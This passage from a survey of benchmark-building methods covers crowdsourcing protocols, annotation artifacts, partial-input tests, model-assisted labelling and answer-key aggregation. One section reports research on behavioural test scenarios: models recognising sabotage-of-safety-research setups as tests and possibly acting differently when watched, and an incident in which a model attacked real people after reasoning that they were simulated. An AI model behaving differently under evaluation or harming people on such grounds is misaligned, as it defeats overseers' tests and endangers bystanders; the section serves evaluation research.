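Bowman and Dahl believed that builders could get harder tests by improving ordinary writing. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested several ways to do this in a randomised trial. Workers wrote multiple-choice questions about a passage, with no model to beat. One group just wrote questions. Another also had to explain why each question was hard and how to answer it. The remaining two groups took a tutorial and went through three practice rounds. After each round, the best writers received feedback and moved on. Experts judged the work in one of these groups, and mostly other crowdworkers judged it in the other.

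Each group produced about 1,500 questions, and ten other people chose answers to 500 of them. A question that a model gets wrong may simply be ambiguous, so the most useful comparison covers only questions on which all ten agreed. The gaps below are the differences in accuracy between people and two models on those questions.

| Group | Cost per question | Unanimous questions | Gap, RoBERTa | Gap, UnifiedQA |
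|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | $1.75 | 71% | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Written explanations | $2.00 | 65% | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Feedback from crowdworkers | $5.00 | 59% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Feedback from experts | $3.76 | 58% | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap for both models. Explanations didn't help, and in a sample of 100, nearly half were copies or near-copies of other explanations, most of them trivial. Crowdworker feedback cost more than expert feedback and worked less well, probably because the crowdworkers had no shared idea of what makes a good question. Their agreement when grading questions was 0.33 on a chance-corrected scale, compared with 0.65 for the experts. The cost shown for expert feedback leaves out the experts' time. Including it would bring the cost to about $4.23.

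People were unanimous on fewer of the questions from the expert-feedback group, so harder questions came with more disagreement even without a model in the loop. The trial also combined training with selection, since only a fifth of the workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round. The better questions may therefore come from teaching people to write them or from picking people who already could. The difference matters a lot to a builder deciding whether to spend money on training or recruitment, though it may not matter to one who only wants good questions.

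Nangia and colleagues show that questions can be made harder without a model in the loop, which is half of Bowman and Dahl's claim. Their trial had no adversarial group, so it doesn't show which method produces better questions for the money.

People on both sides of the dispute helped produce this evidence. Bowman co-wrote the studies by Phang and Nangia, and Kiela co-wrote those by Kaushik and Wallace. Kaushik's study is the most telling in this respect, because its results went largely against the method that Kiela's platform was promoting.

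### Experts and current models

Crowdworkers paid by the question are a poor guide to the professors and doctoral students who write today's hardest benchmarks. Experts may make fewer mistakes, and some care about a question for its own sake, but they also write about subjects where mistakes are harder to notice. Their incentives can still be similar. Humanity's Last Exam offered prizes for questions that beat the models, just as Kaushik and colleagues offered 15 cents, so its contributors had the same reason to avoid whatever the models did well.

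The figures from *Beat the AI* give a rough idea of how a stronger model would affect the share of faulty questions. If only 10% of attempts beat a current model, and unanswerable questions that beat it still made up 7% of all attempts, about 70% of the surviving questions would be unanswerable. This is only an illustration, since the writers, the questions and the rate of mistakes would all differ.

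It is harder to say whether the penalty for the in-loop model has changed. Phang and colleagues measured it on models that were trained for one task and differed mainly in their pretraining. Current models from different companies may share more of their mistakes. If so, the others would also get wrong the questions that the in-loop model gets wrong, and the penalty would shrink. A benchmark builder can check this fairly easily by screening the same pool of draft questions with several models in turn and comparing how models rank on each resulting set, as Phang and colleagues did.

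### Suggestions from a model

A model in the loop can also help people write questions. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) gave annotators an assistant that suggested questions, which they could approve, change or reject. The team collected training data in twenty experimental settings, covering both ordinary and adversarial writing. The assistants made annotation more than 30% faster and raised the rate at which questions fooled the model more than fivefold.

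Whether that improves a benchmark depends on why the model fails more often. If the assistant helps writers find real weaknesses in the model, more sound questions are kept while the number of faulty ones stays the same, so the faulty share falls. That share rises if the assistant mostly suggests odd or ambiguous questions. Speed and fooling rate look equally good in both cases, so a team that uses an assistant also needs to compare how many assisted and unassisted questions other people can answer.

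People who see a model's suggested label first may be drawn towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this on subjective tasks, where more than one label can be reasonable. They showed some crowdworkers labels suggested by a language model and compared those workers' choices with a baseline.

The suggestions didn't make people faster, although speed was the usual reason for offering them, but people did report more confidence in their work. They also accepted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly, and language models scored significantly higher when the researchers used these labels as the answer key.

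This can happen without any improvement in the model. Suppose annotators working alone choose the model's label 60% of the time on a yes-or-no task. If they switch to the model's label in 30% of the cases where they would have disagreed, because they saw its suggestion, agreement rises to 72% (0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40) and the model's score goes up by 12 points.

Agreement *between* annotators also rises. If they judge independently, two annotators agree 52% of the time without suggestions (0.6² + 0.4²) and about 60% of the time with them (0.72² + 0.28²). A builder who treated agreement as a sign of quality would conclude that the suggestions had improved the labels, and the annotators' greater confidence would seem to confirm it.

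Schroeder and colleagues studied subjective labels, so the effect may differ when people can work out the answer. An annotator who sees "4" suggested for the hotel question can count the nights and reject it. But counting takes more effort than agreeing. For a question at the edge of an expert's knowledge, the model's answer may also be the most convincing argument available. The safest approach is to record the person's own answer before showing the model's, much as KLEAR's reviewers judged each draft before seeing the model's list of facts.

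A team might instead let the model annotate alone. *GPT is Not an Annotator* (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could replace human annotators on two social bias benchmarks, WinoQueer and WinoSemitism, which draw on surveys of the communities concerned. Annotators read people's answers about the prejudice they had faced and picked out each harmful statement. This work is expensive and can be distressing, which is a good reason to try automating it.

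The test was easier than the real job in two ways. The researchers prompted the model once for each statement that a person had already found in the answer, but in real use nobody would know that number in advance. They also removed all the survey answers in which people had found nothing, so the test could not show whether the model would invent harms in answers that contained none. Even so, the paper's title and subtitle state that human annotation remains necessary. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model would very likely extract the statements better. A builder who repeats the test should include the answers without harms, because a fluent model may be most misleading when there is nothing to find.

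### Help that workers don't mention

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided who would work with a model, but crowdworkers can also decide this themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) reran an older Mechanical Turk task that asked people to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

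*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that around 30% of crowd workers used a language model when the instructions didn't mention models. Asking workers not to use one and making it less convenient, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

Asking workers not to use models also had a drawback, because their summaries then contained fewer of the essential keywords. The summaries written with a model were good but similar to one another, so a benchmark builder may have to choose between polished answers that lack variety and more varied human answers that contain mistakes.

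Both estimates come from summarising, a task that suits language models particularly well, and both date from 2023. Chatbots have since become much more capable and more widely used, so there is little reason to think workers use them less now. Experts who write or check difficult questions may be just as tempted to use them.

For labelling, the main danger is that annotators' answers stop being independent. Suppose three people label each item and 30% of annotators paste their items into the same chatbot. On about 22% of items, at least two of the three will have done so (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). If the chatbot gives them the same answer, that answer becomes the majority label whatever the third person chose, yet the builder's records still show three human votes.

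Undisclosed model use also makes new experiments harder to run. A trial like Kaushik and colleagues' needs a group that writes without a model. If 30% of that group secretly get the same help as the people assigned to use a model, a true 10-point difference between the groups will appear as about 7 points.

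## Cues that writers leave in the text

Benchmark builders rarely see how people write each sentence, but writers' habits leave patterns in the text. Veselovsky and colleagues used such patterns, along with keystrokes, to estimate how many crowdworkers had relied on a language model. A pattern becomes a cue when it tends to occur with a particular answer.

Reading items one at a time won't reveal most cues, because each item can be correct on its own. "The guest did not pay for breakfast" is a reasonable sentence to check against a hotel bill. It becomes a problem only if most sentences containing "not" in the benchmark are false.

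### The partial-input test

Researchers look for cues by hiding the part of each item that a solver needs. In natural language inference, the sentence-pair task behind SNLI, they hide the first sentence and keep the second, called the hypothesis. In multiple-choice tests, they hide the question and keep the options. They then train a classifier on what remains, or ask a language model to answer from it, and compare the accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer. Higher accuracy means that the visible part contains information about the correct answer.

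Suppose a team has 300 pairs, each a hotel bill and a sentence about it, with 100 pairs for each label. No sentence contains both "not" and "because".

| The sentence contains | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| "because" | 3 | 24 | 3 |
| neither word | 93 | 70 | 67 |

A rule that ignores the bills could answer "contradiction" when a sentence contains "not", "neutral" when it contains "because" and "entailment" otherwise. It would be right on 30 + 24 + 93 = 147 pairs, or 49%, which is about 16 points higher than the 33% from always giving the same answer. The rule gains this much even though more than three-quarters of the sentences contain neither word.

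There are two common ways to measure how strong a cue is. One is the share of sentences with the word that have a given label, which for "not" and contradiction is 30/40, or 75%. The other is the ratio of the observed count to the count expected if the word and the label were unrelated. The expected count here is 40 × 100/300, or about 13, so "not" appears with contradiction 2.25 times as often as expected. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information. Real datasets contain thousands of words, and some will appear mostly with one label by chance, so a builder should test any cue on pairs that weren't used to find it.

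### What the test found in sentence pairs

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Given just the second sentence of each pair, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which draws on more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

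The patterns suggest how workers saved effort. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence mentioned "at least three people", the possibly true one said she was helping to provide for her family, and the false one said she was *not* taking money. Workers often made true sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". They often made possibly true sentences by adding a purpose or an adjective. For false sentences, they often negated something or chose an incompatible activity, such as sleeping. The word "cat" was a sign that a sentence was false, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

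Length was a cue too. About half of the sentences with at least 12 words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Even the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI each appeared in no more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so banning a short list of words would not have removed the problem.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets, which they grouped by how each team had made the pairs.

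| How the team made the pairs | Datasets above the most common label | Gains in those datasets |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote the second sentence | 2 of 2 | 35 points (SNLI), 20 points (MultiNLI) |
| A program made the pairs and people labelled them | 2 of 5 | 5 to 7 points |
| A program converted data from another task | 2 of 3 | 4 and 21 points |

The largest gains came from sentences that people wrote to fit a label, but programs can also leave strong cues. On one of the converted datasets, the classifier scored 86.6% without the first sentence, higher than the best published result of 80.6% with it.

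In the other four datasets, the classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. These were also the four smallest, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so the classifier may have had too little text to learn from. If a benchmark has only a few hundred expert-written items, a classifier's failure is especially weak evidence that the items have no cues.

### Why deleting the easy items doesn't work

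Gururangan and colleagues next divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their classifier had labelled correctly from the second sentence alone, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three leading models of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that researchers had overestimated the field's progress. That is probably right, but wrong labels may account for some of the gap, because the pairs that a classifier appears to get wrong include some that were mislabelled.

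Keeping only the hard pairs can create new cues. If the hotel team deleted the 30 contradictions containing "not", none of the ten remaining sentences with "not" would be a contradiction, so the word would rule that label out. Gururangan and colleagues also point out that the easy pairs are not wrong. A dog is an animal, and a test of inference should include that kind of step. They suggest balancing cues across the labels. For the hotel team, this would mean writing equal numbers of true, undecided and false sentences with "not".

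Adversarial writing is another possible remedy. Classifiers given only the second sentence do poorly on the dataset that Nie and colleagues collected, but in its last two rounds a strong model given both sentences did hardly any better.

### Cues that start in the instructions

Some of SNLI's cues can be traced to the guidelines its builders gave workers. In the guidelines' example of two dogs running through a field, the true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most strongly associated with entailment. The example's neutral sentence, one that might be true, added a purpose, "to catch a stick", as workers' neutral sentences often did.

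In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of copying in 14 benchmarks. For each one, they found the most common wording pattern among the examples in the instructions, then searched for it in the collected data. On average, 73% of the examples and about 61% of the collected items had the pattern. In Quoref, a test of working out who or what a passage refers to, 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the questions that workers wrote asked for the name of a person or thing.

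These averages overstate the copying, because some of the patterns are common in English. For example, "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did" would turn up in almost any set of questions. Parmar and colleagues respond that similar tasks have different dominant patterns, and that each pattern matches its task's instructions. They also ran a small experiment in which graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks from instructions with or without examples.

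| Share of questions with the dominant pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| How long an event lasts ("How long...") | 68% | 38% |
| Who or what a passage refers to ("What is the name...") | 32% | 8% |

Only ten people took part, so the numbers are rough, but the effect of examples seems to depend on the task. "How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, and people used it often without prompting. Few people would have asked for a name so often if they hadn't seen it in the examples.

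The effect on scores was modest. Parmar and colleagues trained a separate model for each of seven benchmarks, using a small version of the language model T5 for six and a specialised model for the seventh. On average, these models scored 56.4 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. On the six T5 benchmarks, a larger version of T5 averaged 54.8 with the pattern and 53.4 without it. Current models are far larger, so familiar wording may now raise their scores very little. Whichever model is tested, though, repeated wording still leaves a benchmark less varied. A test of temporal reasoning covers less than its name suggests if nearly nine in ten of its questions about duration use the same phrase. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample of examples from a growing pool.

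### Cues from individual writers

A few people often write most of a benchmark. One person wrote 24% of the questions in OpenBookQA, an elementary science benchmark. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used three datasets to test whether models could learn the habits of such writers.

Telling a BERT model who had written each item raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance. When trained to name the writer from the text, the model was good at recognising the five most prolific writers in CommonsenseQA, with scores of 0.76 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was poor at recognising those in MultiNLI, where the work was spread more evenly among writers.

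The most practical experiment kept some writers' questions out of the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on questions by each of five such writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. The samples were small, some with only about 50 questions, and the results varied a lot between runs, but the drop was large for all five writers.

Geva and colleagues tested whether models' lower accuracy on new writers' questions was just due to harder questions. They took one prolific writer at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that person's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few examples should not have helped so much if the questions were simply harder. In MultiNLI, the same change made little difference, so the gaps between writers in that dataset seem to come mostly from difficulty.

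Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test sets, as Nie and colleagues did. Many current benchmarks have no training set, which removes the most direct way for a model to learn a writer's habits. But when a team releases half of its questions and holds back the other half, the same people usually wrote both, so a model trained on the public half may score higher on the private half without getting better at the task.

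### Answering from the options alone

Current language models can take a partial-input test without further training. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairs of model and benchmark, the model beat the score for always choosing the most common answer, by as much as 33 points. Memorised questions alone did not explain these results.

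A year later, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the test with twelve newer models, and all scored well above chance. Without seeing the questions, GPT-5 chose the right option for 55.7% of ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. Letting models reason before answering improved the choices-only score in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, fewer than when they could see the question.

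The models' written reasoning offers some evidence of how they chose answers without seeing the question. Sometimes they guessed in the way test writers worry about, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones, or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question on ARC, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, but only 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, though this reasoning passed several standard checks of consistency.

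*BenchMarker*, a tool for checking multiple-choice questions, distinguishes between using a shortcut in the options and inferring the question from them. In one example, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it worked out that the question is about recycling. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) flag an item only if a majority of three models can answer it from the options *and* the question they infer doesn't match the real one. This is stricter than counting every success as a flaw. But a question that a solver can reconstruct from its options may still be too easy, since the options help the solver find the answer.

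Writers can sometimes repair such an item by changing one option. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because everything else belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle. This is a single case, but it matches an old rule for exam writers that all the options should be the same kind of thing.

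### Cues in text that models write

Having a model write the text doesn't remove the cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had three language models write the second sentences for an inference dataset, and classifiers could again predict the labels without the first sentence. A classifier trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI's human-written ones. Models seem to leave similar cues, so a team that uses several for variety may get less than it expects.

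Using a model to repair old questions can cause problems too. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular set of exam questions, used a model to write extra wrong options. Scores fell, as intended, but *BenchMarker* found implausible options and questions with more than one right answer. Implausible options make guessing easier, while multiple right answers lower scores unfairly, so a lower average is poor evidence that the new options were good.

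Some builders now routinely run partial-input tests. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference benchmark on Southeast Asian cultures, tested two versions of the model Gemma 3 on the second sentence alone. Their scores fell from 77% or more to between 21% and 29%. Because this is below the 33.3% expected from guessing among three labels, the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple cues.

The large drop is reassuring, but the comparison with 33.3% is less so. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a label's items that a model finds with the share of its uses of that label that are correct. If they are averaged evenly over three equally common labels, a model that always answers "neutral" scores about 17%, although it is right a third of the time. A model that scores 25% may therefore still be more accurate than chance. A model that has never trained on the dataset also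 can't learn that, say, "traditional" usually goes with entailment there. Training a small classifier on part of the data would be a harder test and would take little compute.

### Whether models use the cues when they see everything

If a model beats chance when the question is removed, the remaining text must contain a cue to the answer. The model may still use the question when it has one, so this result doesn't prove that any model's score on the full input depends on the cue.

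In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested whether models rely on the answer options alone. They used a contrast set, a collection of items arranged so that a model relying on this shortcut would lose points, and drew its 820 questions from six commonsense benchmarks on which choices-only accuracy was high. Twelve language models showed no sign of relying on the options alone when they could also see the question. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that models don't owe their high rankings merely to this shortcut.

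The 2018 results suggest the opposite, but they come from a different kind of model. Those models were trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs from the same dataset, so they could learn its cues, and their scores fell sharply where the cues didn't help. A general language model that wasn't trained on the benchmark is less likely to rely on a cue instead of the question.

A model may use cues only when it cannot otherwise answer a question, but they can still raise its score. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a set of four-option questions without cues. If it guesses at random on the rest, it will score 70%. If it can pick the right option from the choices alone on 55.7% of the rest, it will score about 82%, a gain of 12 points.

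The 2025 study contains a hint that this happens on hard questions. On the graduate-level questions in SuperGPQA, three models that answered without reasoning first did about as well with the options alone as with the question and options together. Either they were getting very little from the questions or the questions were too hard for them. When the same models reasoned before answering, the gap between their scores with and without the question widened noticeably. A builder can learn more by reporting both scores than by reporting either one, especially on hard benchmarks, where models are most likely to be guessing.

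### Scenarios that look like tests

Tests of how a model behaves have a related problem. To find out whether an agent would sabotage its user's work, for example, builders write a scenario in which it could. If the wording or setting reveals that the scenario is invented, the model may behave better than it would in real use, or differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked at what reveals that such scenarios are artificial. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. Petri's transcripts often contained suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake results, and users who didn't act like real ones. The team rebuilt the setting to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's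 coding agent, copying its tools and its pattern of requests.

They then separated two sources of suspicion, the environment and the task. To test the environment, they took real coding sessions by the institute's staff, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in the simulation. Models saw one real and one simulated transcript and had to say which was more likely to be a test. Most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The simulated environment therefore seems to have contained few cues that it was a test, though this may not hold for other kinds of use, because the real sessions all came from one organisation and one model.

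However, when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, every model judged the simulated transcripts more test-like than the real ones. Better tools and more natural users can't fix this, because the situation is unusual. Souly and colleagues note that such suspicion does less harm if models would meet the same tasks in real use, since they would be suspicious there too. Writers can therefore start from situations that deployed models encounter and add as little as possible. They can also put ordinary tasks in the same setting so that the setting alone doesn't predict a temptation, just as they can balance "not" across the labels so that the word alone doesn't predict the label.

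Instructions to a model also leave traces in the text it writes. Souly and colleagues told the model running their simulation to look for misaligned behaviour. When they gave it a harmless task, such as improving a model's mathematics, it sometimes changed the task to a more troubling one, such as teaching models to solve pupils' homework instead of helping the pupils learn. The tested models then refused more often. The team had to remove the instruction to get an ordinary scenario, much as a benchmark builder might remove a leading example from the guidelines for crowdworkers.

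Asking people whether a scenario is realistic is useful, but their answers don't show whether a model would recognise it as a test. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a set of behavioural tests, five people rated each of 100 scenarios, and the average for plausibility was 3.86 out of 5. The paper attributes this moderate score partly to deliberate attacks, such as attempts to talk a model out of its rules. People may miss signs that a model picks up, or object to things it ignores, so a builder also needs to compare the scenarios with real transcripts, as UK AISI did.

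Some models raise the possibility of a test without being asked. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases when it answered without reasoning first, and the early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7%. Mentioning the possibility doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, cites a narrower measure from Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a review of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say in which direction those choices changed, or by how much. Without this information, a writer can't tell whether a more realistic scenario would reveal worse behaviour.

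A model can also wrongly believe that it is in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to its assigned task. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated, so a builder shouldn't discard a scenario just because a model has called it fake.

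## Repeat labelling and the making of the answer key

An item can be free of cues and still have the wrong answer key. Often no single person can settle the key, so builders combine several people's judgements. Different ways of combining the same judgements can give different keys, and some disagreements remain however many people a builder asks.

### From several judgements to one key

The cheapest way to make an answer key is to use the question writer's own answer, as Humanity's Last Exam does. This works well if the writer has proved the answer or can look it up, but if the writer is wrong, there are no other labellers to outvote them.

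A majority vote protects against one person's slip. In SNLI, for example, a label needed three votes out of five. But a three-to-two vote puts the same label in the answer key as a unanimous one, though it is much weaker evidence. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a sentence pair neutral and 40% would call it an entailment, a random panel of five will choose entailment about 32% of the time.

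Some teams use adjudication, in which a senior expert reads the annotators' reasons and decides the disputed items. This suits specialist questions, where two novices may outvote the one person who knows the answer. However, the expert's blind spots can then affect the key for any disputed item.

A builder can also keep all the labels. The key for the pair above would be "60% neutral, 40% entailment", and a model would score well if its own probabilities were close to those. This takes many more labels per item, and it makes little sense for a question with a provable answer. For example, 2100 is not a leap year, so a good model shouldn't give a 40% probability that it is, even if 40% of people think so.

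### Weighting annotators with the Dawid-Skene procedure

A builder who knew which annotators were reliable could give their votes more weight. But finding out who is reliable seems to require the right answers, which are what the builder is looking for. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way around this problem, which estimates the answers and the annotators' reliability together:

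1. Take the majority answer to each question as a provisional key.
2. Estimate how often each annotator is right, using the provisional key.
3. Work out the probability of each possible answer to each question, giving more weight to annotators with higher estimated accuracy.
4. Estimate the annotators' accuracy again from these probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

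The full procedure estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, because someone may rarely miss a contradiction but often mistake a neutral pair for an entailment. It also estimates how common each answer is. A small example can omit both and use a single accuracy for each annotator.

Suppose five annotators, A to E, answer ten questions with two possible answers each. On nine of the questions, four annotators agree and one dissents, with C, D and E each dissenting three times. On the tenth, the hotel question set in 2100, A and B answer 3 nights, but C, D and E forget that 2100 is not a leap year and answer 4, so the majority answer is wrong.

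A and B match the majority answer on 9 questions out of 10, and C, D and E match it on 7 out of 10. Treating these rates as accuracies, A and B are each 9 times as likely to give the right answer as the wrong one, so together they favour "3" by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. C, D and E are each 7/3 times as likely to be right as wrong, so together they favour "4" by a factor of (7/3)³, or about 12.7. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the answer is 3 is 81 / (81 + 12.7), or about 86%.

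| | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy of A and B | 90% | 98% |
| Estimated accuracy of C, D and E | 70% | 61% |
| Probability that the answer is 3 | 86% | 99.9% |

The procedure overturns the majority because A and B agreed with the others on every other question. The probability it gives its answer is too high, because ten questions are too few to show that anyone is 98% accurate.

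It also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so it would rate A and B as just as reliable if both had copied their answers from the same chatbot. Later versions also estimate each item's difficulty, so a mistake on a hard item counts less against an annotator (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, 2026).

On subjective tasks, weighting by reliability can also marginalise people whose views are unusual but consistent, as Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Humans Hallucinate Too*. This method counts someone who often disagrees with the rest as inaccurate, whatever the reason.

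### Disagreement that more labels don't remove

If disagreement came only from occasional slips, a large enough panel would give a clear answer to almost every item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on nearly 500 sentence pairs of the kind found in SNLI. They had 50 people rate each pair on a graded scale instead of choosing one of three labels. Disagreement often persisted as they added ratings and when they changed how much context people saw.

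For ChaosNLI, a larger study of the same question, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items, as reported in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. From SNLI and MultiNLI they took only items on which just three of the original five annotators had agreed. They also used all the development items from αNLI, in which people choose the more likely explanation of how a story got from its beginning to its end. A separate panel then supplied another 100 labels per item for 200 items from each source.

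| Source | Items | Original labels per item | New majority differed from old label | Second panel's majority matched the first's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, disputed items | 1,514 | 5 | 25.0% | 94% |
| MultiNLI, disputed items | 1,599 | 5 | 31.8% | 86% |
| αNLI, all items | 1,532 | 1 | 10.6% | 97% |

The changed labels amount to only 4% to 5% of the full SNLI and MultiNLI development sets, since most items in those sets were less disputed. But for the disputed items, five votes were clearly too few. Even 100 votes were not quite enough in MultiNLI, where two large panels reached different majority labels for about one item in seven.

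Two examples show the difference between an unlucky vote and a lasting split. In the first, the original annotators had voted three to two that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 called this neutral, presumably because headphones can be silent. In the second, a person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise, and annotators judged whether the person "is falling to safety". The new annotators split evenly, with 50 calling this entailment and 50 calling it neutral.

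Carelessness probably can't explain an even split like that one. Workers had to pass an entry test, which about 40% failed on the SNLI and MultiNLI items. One in ten of the later questions was a hidden check whose answer nearly everyone agrees on, and workers who did badly on these checks lost access to the task. The remaining workers' accuracy on them levelled off at around 92%. With errors at that rate, an item on which workers would otherwise all agree would get a vote of roughly 92 to 8.

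Models from 2020 matched the majority label about 90% of the time on the examples where people agreed most, but only about 50% of the time where they agreed least. Nie and colleagues question whether improving scores on the low-agreement examples is worthwhile. When a panel splits 52 to 48, a model that picks the majority label has not understood the sentence any better than one that picks the other label.

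### Separating mistakes from legitimate differences

A large panel shows how people split but not why. Some of the 50 people who chose "entailment" for the parachute example might change their minds on a second look. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked annotators to explain their labels and later to judge the explanations.

Four annotators labelled 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items. Three were master's students in computational linguistics, and the fourth was the study's first author. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

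For one item, annotators judged whether a newspaper price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" implied that the newspaper inserts in question could cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, one contradiction and two neutral. The annotators who had chosen entailment and contradiction later rejected their own reasons, which left only neutral. But two of the other three annotators still accepted the reason for contradiction after its author had rejected it.

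| | Before judging | Author still accepts the explanation | Most other annotators accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations remaining | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, and it can handle several labels per item. The rise in alpha is partly automatic, because removing labels that other people reject is bound to increase agreement.

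The number of labels per item is more informative. If every item had one right answer, the average would be 1, so the first round had 0.76 extra labels per item. About a third of these extra labels disappeared when annotators judged their own explanations, and more than 60% when the other annotators judged them. Much of the disagreement was therefore error, but the estimate depends on who judges the explanations. Annotators judging their own work may keep a mistaken label, or give up a reasonable one after reading three other explanations.

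Vote counts were only a rough guide to which labels were errors. Of the 100 labels that ChaosNLI's crowdworkers had chosen least often, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random sample. The other annotators found 47 by judging the explanations, and GPT-4, which also read the explanations, found 46. Asking a few trained people for their reasons therefore seems more useful than collecting many more votes without them.

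In 2026, Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data to test whether the annotators were trying to find one shared answer or each had a consistent answer of their own. They reasoned that if there was one shared answer, most of the variation should come from some items being harder than others. If each annotator had their own answer, the variation should come from differences between annotators and from particular pairs who tend to accept each other's explanations.

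Chew and colleagues conclude that the second description fits better, but the numbers are less clear. The variance between judges was 1.16, which could mean only that some were stricter than others. The variance between items was nearly as large, at 0.94, while the variance between pairs of people was only 0.23. With just four annotators, none of these estimates is very reliable. They also caution that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training rather than a legitimate interpretation.

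### Changing the format or the annotators

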